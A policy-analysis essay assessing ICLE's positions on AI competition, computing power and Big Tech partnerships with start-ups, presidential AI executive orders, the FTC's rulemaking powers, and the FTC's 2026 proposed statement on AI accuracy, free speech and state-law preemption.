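The FTC and Kanter had both named computing power alongside data, but ICLE wrote very little about it in its filing. ICLE mentioned that large firms were designing chips to depend less on Nvidia, the leading supplier, and that start-ups could use the large firms' infrastructure, but it did not examine whether a shortage of chips or the cost of training could keep competitors out.

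Their arguments about data do not apply to computing power. Many companies can train on the same public text at once, but a chip training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. Computing power is also expensive. The FTC's staff quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that this would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

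The omission weakens ICLE's own case. ICLE argues in the filing that the large platforms might be OpenAI's strongest competitors, so enforcers should not hold them back. That was a reasonable prediction, but the platforms' advantages as challengers included their money and data centres. If those assets help the platforms compete with OpenAI, they could also help them dominate AI, even if the platforms' data counts for little.

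### Partnerships

ICLE defended three deals between large firms and AI start-ups. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, then worth $18.4 billion, which would have given Amazon a stake of about 22%. Amazon reportedly received no board seat or special voting rights. Microsoft had invested $16 million in the French developer Mistral, less than 1% of Mistral's $2.1 billion value. Microsoft had also hired two of the three founders of the start-up Inflection and paid $620 million for the nonexclusive right to sell access to Inflection's model. Manne and colleagues conceded that the payment might give Microsoft limited control over Inflection, but saw no evidence that it would.

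They argued that such deals increase competition, because large firms can take risks that other investors cannot and can offer a start-up infrastructure as well as cash. They added that OpenAI might be pleased if enforcers blocked funding for one of its rivals.

The 2025 staff findings overlap with these examples only on Amazon and Anthropic, where they partly support ICLE by citing reports that Amazon's shares in Anthropic, like Google's, carried no votes. Britain's competition authority also closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's dealings with Anthropic after finding that its merger powers did not cover them. ICLE had said that merger law did not cover hiring like Microsoft's from Inflection, but the British authority treated that hiring as a merger and cleared it.

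ICLE's claim that none of the deals involved "any competitively significant behavioral commitments" was weaker. The Wall Street Journal had reported in November 2023 that Anthropic had to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, as the FTC's staff noted. Amazon was in effect paying for part of its stake with computing and gaining a large customer. The promise committed a great deal of Anthropic's cloud spending in advance, although Amazon was not the only supplier, since Anthropic had also agreed to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

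ICLE said in its filing only that there were "no reports" of terms restricting outsiders' access to the start-ups' models. The FTC's staff later found that "multiple partnerships" limited how developers could work with other cloud providers or companies. Two of the three partnerships they studied involved Anthropic, so at least one of those must have contained such limits. The published version leaves out whether it was the partnership with Amazon or the one with Google, so the finding weakens ICLE's reassurance but does not disprove it.

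ICLE's examples also left out the largest partnership, between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, which was public knowledge. It also had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until five days before ICLE filed. Reuters reported that Microsoft gave up the seat to stave off antitrust scrutiny. If so, the enforcers' attention affected the partnership without a lawsuit.

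### Which market

Before deciding whether a company has market power, enforcers usually have to define the market, meaning the products that customers would switch between if one became more expensive or worse. Manne and colleagues argue that "AI" is not a market. A translation program competes with human translators as well as with other programs, and few people would regard an AI spell-checker as a different product from an ordinary one. The definition can decide a case, because a company that sells 60% of AI translations has only 12% of the wider market if AI does a fifth of all translation.

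The filing suggests that enforcers should ask who the customers are, what they are buying, and whether AI changes the product enough to create a separate market. Kanter partly agreed. In the conversation ProMarket transcribed, he warned against talking about AI as "just this one single technology".

This is sound advice, but it limits what ICLE can conclude from ChatGPT. If chatbots, cloud services and chips are separate markets, fierce competition between chatbots does not show that firms compete to supply the computers they run on. A human translator may be a substitute for a translation program, but not for the computers needed to train a large model.

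### The market since 2024

ICLE's doubts about the platforms' advantage in models have largely held up. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed among the leading developers, and neither is a large Web 2.0-era platform. Google became a much stronger competitor after it replaced Bard with Gemini, as ICLE had thought a large platform might, but it has not driven either out. Anthropic is the kind of challenger that ICLE expected partnerships to fund. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere, or whether Amazon and Google would have demanded more control if enforcers had not been watching.

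Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the competitive pressure. Manne and colleagues quote Susan Athey, formerly the Justice Department's chief antitrust economist, who thought two or three sufficiently good open models might be enough to restrain commercial developers. But large platforms such as Meta and Google have released some of the best-known open models, and anyone who runs one at scale still needs chips.

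Partnerships have loosened as well. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025, and later that year OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon.

The size of that contract supports Khan's argument about computing power. It is more than nine times the $4 billion that Anthropic promised to spend with Amazon in 2023.

A start-up that can make promises of this size has clearly not been shut out of the market for computing. But few other start-ups could make such promises, and a newcomer might need to. The contract's value also does not show how easily OpenAI could switch to another provider.

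The details of such contracts would help to settle the dispute. Khan's case would be much stronger if cloud firms charged independent developers more than they charged their partners for the same service, made independent developers wait longer for chips, or penalised partners for using another supplier. Her case would also be stronger if promising developers sold themselves to cloud firms because they could not get computing power any other way. ICLE's case would be stronger if Anthropic and OpenAI regularly moved work between suppliers to get better prices, or if a developer with no cloud firm behind it became one of the leading developers. The FTC could ask for most of this information under Section 6(b), as it did in 2024.

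## How far presidents and the FTC can act on AI without Congress

The FTC used a power that Congress had plainly given it when it ordered five technology companies to hand over documents in 2024. Presidents Biden and Trump have also asked agencies to act on AI under much vaguer statutes, or ones Congress wrote for other purposes.

### Biden's order of October 2023

In Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government on their training plans, who held a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and how they protected those weights from theft. The developers also had to report the results of tests in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

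Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster at that threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

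Biden invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950 as his statutory authority. The argument for using it is that the Act lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether industry can meet the country's defence needs, and Commerce had long surveyed industries this way. A model that could help someone attack a power grid is arguably a defence matter, and Biden asked developers only to provide information, not to seek permission. Critics replied that Congress had not meant the Act for continuous oversight of software. No court settled the question. Commerce proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order.

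Section 5.3 of the order, on competition, used much softer wording for the FTC. Biden "encouraged" the commission to consider whether to use its existing powers, including rulemaking, to ensure fair competition in AI and protect consumers and workers. He did not command it to act, because the FTC is an independent commission and the order's definition of "agency" excluded such bodies.

### Whether the FTC can make competition rules

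Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, criticized section 5.3 on ICLE's blog four days after Biden signed the order. *The Biden Executive Order on AI* (Abbott, 2023) calls it "almost certain" that the FTC had no authority to make competition rules. Abbott added that no statute specifically empowers the FTC to protect workers, and that nobody had shown that the benefits of intervention would exceed the costs. He wrote the article alone, so these arguments should not be attributed to Manne.

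The complaint about costs was premature, because Biden had asked the FTC only to consider acting, and the commission would have had to justify any rule when it proposed one. It never proposed a competition rule for AI. Abbott is right that the FTC Act does not single out workers, but employers compete for staff, and antitrust law already forbids them to agree on wages.

Abbott did not discuss the reporting duties that the order placed on AI developers. He wrote that its security provisions, which contained those duties, "do not warrant further discussion" and later that he was not qualified to comment on them. His article therefore does not address Biden's boldest use of presidential power.

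The dispute about competition rules is over how broadly to read section 6(g) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission make rules for carrying out the Act. In 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington read the section broadly and upheld a rule requiring petrol stations to post octane ratings. Khan's FTC relied on the same reading in April 2024, when it banned most noncompete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a rival.

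Three federal judges then disagreed about whether the FTC had the power to issue the ban. One in Pennsylvania thought it probably did and refused to suspend the ban. One in Florida accepted that the FTC could make some competition rules, but thought this one was probably too important to issue without clearer authority from Congress. In August 2024 a judge in Texas set the ban aside nationwide, ruling that section 6(g) does not allow binding competition rules at all. The FTC dropped its appeals in September 2025, so no higher court resolved the disagreement. "Almost certain" was too strong given that the judges disagreed, but there is now a serious risk that a court would set aside any competition rule for AI.

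### Waiting for evidence under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and called for an AI action plan. In a March 2025 comment on that plan, Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, recommended regulating in small steps in response to observed harms. He also asked for federal guidelines that would override contradictory state rules.

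Later that year, ICLE called this approach "strategic forbearance" in comments to the White House science office. It rests on option value, in this case the value of being able to act later with better information. The comments quote Gus Hurwitz and Manne, who extend the error-cost point about lasting legal mistakes to agency rules and want regulators "to consider that they might be wrong".

ICLE's model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. Congress stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing rules to protect the people on board until it had more experience, unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. ICLE credits the law with helping to create a thriving industry.

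The example doesn't fit ICLE's position well. The FAA kept licensing launches during the pause, whereas ICLE opposes licensing for AI. Congress also meant the pause to last eight years but has repeatedly extended it, most recently to 2028. Waiting works only if someone collects the evidence, and Biden's reporting requirements would have supplied some of it.

Some existing laws assume a human operator. ICLE notes that pilots need a medical certificate, which makes no sense for an autonomous aircraft. It asks agencies to use waivers and trial programmes until they can replace such rules with performance standards.

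### Trump's orders on state laws and model review

State legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, according to figures that ICLE cites. Congress declined to block state AI laws that July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. Trump responded in December with Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to act against state laws that the administration considered too burdensome.

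Stout praised that order in ICLE's *Executive Order to Establish Unified National AI Standard Secures U.S. Competitiveness* (2025). He said splitting core technical rules among 50 states would be "an act of self-sabotage," but he wanted states to keep their traditional powers over fraud, privacy, consumer protection and crime. He also welcomed the White House's March 2026 legislative proposals, though he said in an ICLE statement (2026) that it would take legislation and litigation to settle the limits of state authority.

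Stout was more worried by the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It invites developers of the most capable models to work with security agencies for up to 30 days before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he approved of both features but warned that a review based on classified tests and official decisions could "grow teeth later", and that a future administration might use it to pressure developers over lawful content.

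*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the same mechanism with approval. According to the piece, the order disclaims mandatory review but creates what such a regime would most need, a government benchmark for detecting when a model has become dangerous. Both commentators therefore think the voluntary system could become compulsory, but they disagree about whether that would be bad.

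Stout's warning is plausible, since a developer that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse an invitation from the National Security Agency. He is less convincing when he argues that a single release may add little risk because models get better at finding software flaws in small steps. Small steps can still add up to a dangerous model, so someone has to test whether a model has reached that point.

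### The FTC's accuracy statement

Trump's December order also directed the FTC to explain, within 90 days, when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Biden had encouraged the commission to consider acting, but had not directed it to. By the time of the order, Trump had removed the commission's two Democrats. The FTC approved a proposal by two votes to none and announced it on 1 July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. It appeared in the Federal Register as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026).

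The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory of deception. According to the FTC, AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as they can. A company that secretly trains a system to pursue some other aim may therefore deceive them. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it regards as "historical injustices".

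Honest mistakes do not violate the law, but a company may violate it by misstating how often they happen. A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but a line "buried in terms of service" is not enough.

There is a good case for part of this. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to recommend hotels that pay it a commission, and tells nobody. Users who ask for the best hotel get a recommendation based on commissions, and can't easily find out. The FTC could object to that without taking a view on politics.

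In ICLE's comment of 24 July, Ben Sperry, Daniel Gilman and Manne accept that the FTC Act covers AI companies and support the FTC's wish for a national AI policy. But they say the statement needs "substantial revision" because it gives companies little idea of what would break the law, neglects free speech and gets preemption wrong.

### What would count as deception

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

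The FTC's case against DoNotPay, which ICLE had cited with approval in 2025, shows how the test applies to a specific claim. The company advertised a "robot lawyer" that could stand in for a human one, a claim that would clearly matter to a customer deciding whether to hire a lawyer. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether the product could do this.

Sperry, Gilman and Manne doubt that chatbot companies have made any comparable promise. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Gab and xAI give similar warnings. xAI's chatbot Grok is described as "truth-seeking", but they think a court might dismiss that as puffery, vague boasting that buyers don't take seriously.

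These warnings do not fully answer the FTC, because they tell users that a system makes mistakes, not that its developer steers it on purpose. The FTC had already set ordinary mistakes aside, and a warning about errors would not excuse the secret hotel commissions. The authors argue more convincingly that none of these policies promises complete ideological neutrality. The FTC would need evidence, such as consumer testing, to prove that users expect it anyway.

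### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

The comment's broadest argument is about the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The argument is that AI developers make editorial judgements when they choose training material and decide what a model may say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that governments interfere with protected speech when they try to change the mix of views in social-media platforms' main feeds. Some trial courts have protected search results too, including those of the Chinese search engine Baidu, which critics had accused of censoring pro-democracy material.

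The First Amendment often protects false statements as well. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. The authors infer that the FTC could not treat a chatbot's false answer as an injury in itself. It could still challenge a false advertisement for the chatbot, because commercial speech has less protection.

They would rely largely on competition to correct biased answers. They note that Google quickly changed its chatbot after a public outcry over ideologically charged false outputs in 2024. But those errors were easy to see. Customers cannot switch chatbots over a bias they have not noticed, and the FTC says this unnoticed bias is the problem it wants to address.

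The law is also less settled than the comment suggests. Only four justices joined the main opinion in *Alvarez*, and two others reached the same result with a less demanding test. The comment quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* for the rule that an activity must be "inherently expressive", and says AI companies readily qualify. But Barrett also questioned in that opinion whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

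Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims and leaving editorial choices alone. That argument works for a company that advertises neutrality but secretly trains its model for something else, but less well for the "historical injustices" example, because an official would first have to decide which account of history was accurate.

### Why the FTC Act displaces few state laws

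Colorado's AI law is the FTC's main example of a state law that may conflict with the FTC Act. The FTC fears that a developer will make its system less accurate to avoid liability for discrimination and hide the change from customers. It argues that federal law overrides a state law that "requires an AI firm to deceive its customers".

Federal law can implicitly displace state law in three main ways, and Sperry, Gilman and Manne argue that none of them applies here. In the first, Congress takes over regulation of a whole field. The FTC relied on a 1988 Supreme Court case about natural gas, which federal law regulated comprehensively. Consumer protection is different because states have long enforced their own laws alongside the FTC Act, and many of those laws are modelled on it.

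Federal law also overrides state law when nobody could obey both. The Supreme Court found such a conflict in 2011, because federal rules barred makers of generic drugs from changing labels that state law required them to change. The authors know of no state AI law that creates this problem. A developer in Colorado could satisfy both state and federal law by adjusting a hiring tool to reduce discrimination and telling its customers what it had done.

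The remaining ground for preemption is that a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might argue that states may push developers into adjustments that are hard to explain fully, which would make hidden distortion more likely. But that is a prediction about how companies will behave, and the FTC has not shown that Colorado's law has this effect. The FTC can't preempt Colorado's law by issuing a policy statement, because any preemption must come from the FTC Act, and the authors expect courts to give the commission's reading of the Act little deference.

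Several groups wanted the FTC to abandon the statement. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked it to withdraw the proposal. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) argued in *Comments of Free Press* that the FTC has no authority to dictate AI outputs. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of EFF, a digital-rights group, wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth", a phrase that also appears at the end of ICLE's comment.

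The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the FTC's premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate or deceives its users. Whether it does depends on what the system is supposed to predict. A hiring tool trained on a prejudiced manager's past decisions may accurately predict whom that manager would hire, but removing its bias could make it better at finding people who would do the job well.

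Comments closed on 31 July 2026. The statement was still a proposal in early August, and it is unclear whether the FTC has since adopted a final version.

### National rules and state courts

Manne and his colleagues have been fairly consistent about the FTC's powers. In July 2026 they told a Republican commission that its legal theory did not work. Their criticism is more credible because they shared the commission's goal of a national AI policy and so had a reason to accept the theory. But ICLE has been gentler with Trump than Abbott was with Biden. Abbott wanted parts of Biden's order withdrawn, while ICLE asked the FTC only to revise its statement. When Stout praised the December order, he did not mention its instruction to the FTC, which his colleagues later found hard to reconcile with the law.

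ICLE's position on state law is harder to defend. It wants uniform national rules, but it also prefers general law, applied case by case, to special rules for AI, and much of that general law is state law, which the courts of 50 states develop separately. In its 2025 comments, ICLE tried to reconcile these aims by asking Congress to bar state laws on how companies design, train and test models, while leaving states free to enforce general laws on fraud, discrimination and injury.

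That division fails in an ordinary product-liability case. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining two medicines, and an injured customer sues in state court. To decide whether the product was defective, the jury may have to consider whether the company should have trained or tested it differently. If juries in two states disagree, developers face the kind of patchwork of state rules that ICLE wants to prevent.

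Using the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 as a template, as ICLE proposes, would make the conflict worse. The Act bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. The Supreme Court used it in 1992 to stop states from applying their general consumer-protection laws to fare advertisements, and in 2014 to throw out a passenger's common-law claim about a frequent-flyer programme. ICLE wants "similarly broad" wording for AI, which could block the lawsuits that ICLE says states should keep. Congress could expressly preserve injury claims, as it did in the federal car-safety law, but then developers would not have uniform rules.

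The free-speech argument is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 suggestion by Manne and his co-signatories that the government study product liability and strict liability as alternatives to licensing. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, its developer can raise that defence against an injured customer as well as against the FTC. The 2026 comment quotes the judge in the Baidu case, who saw a strong argument that search results are immune from "most, if not all, kinds of civil liability". The comment lists exceptions such as defamation and fraud, but careless advice about medicines is neither.
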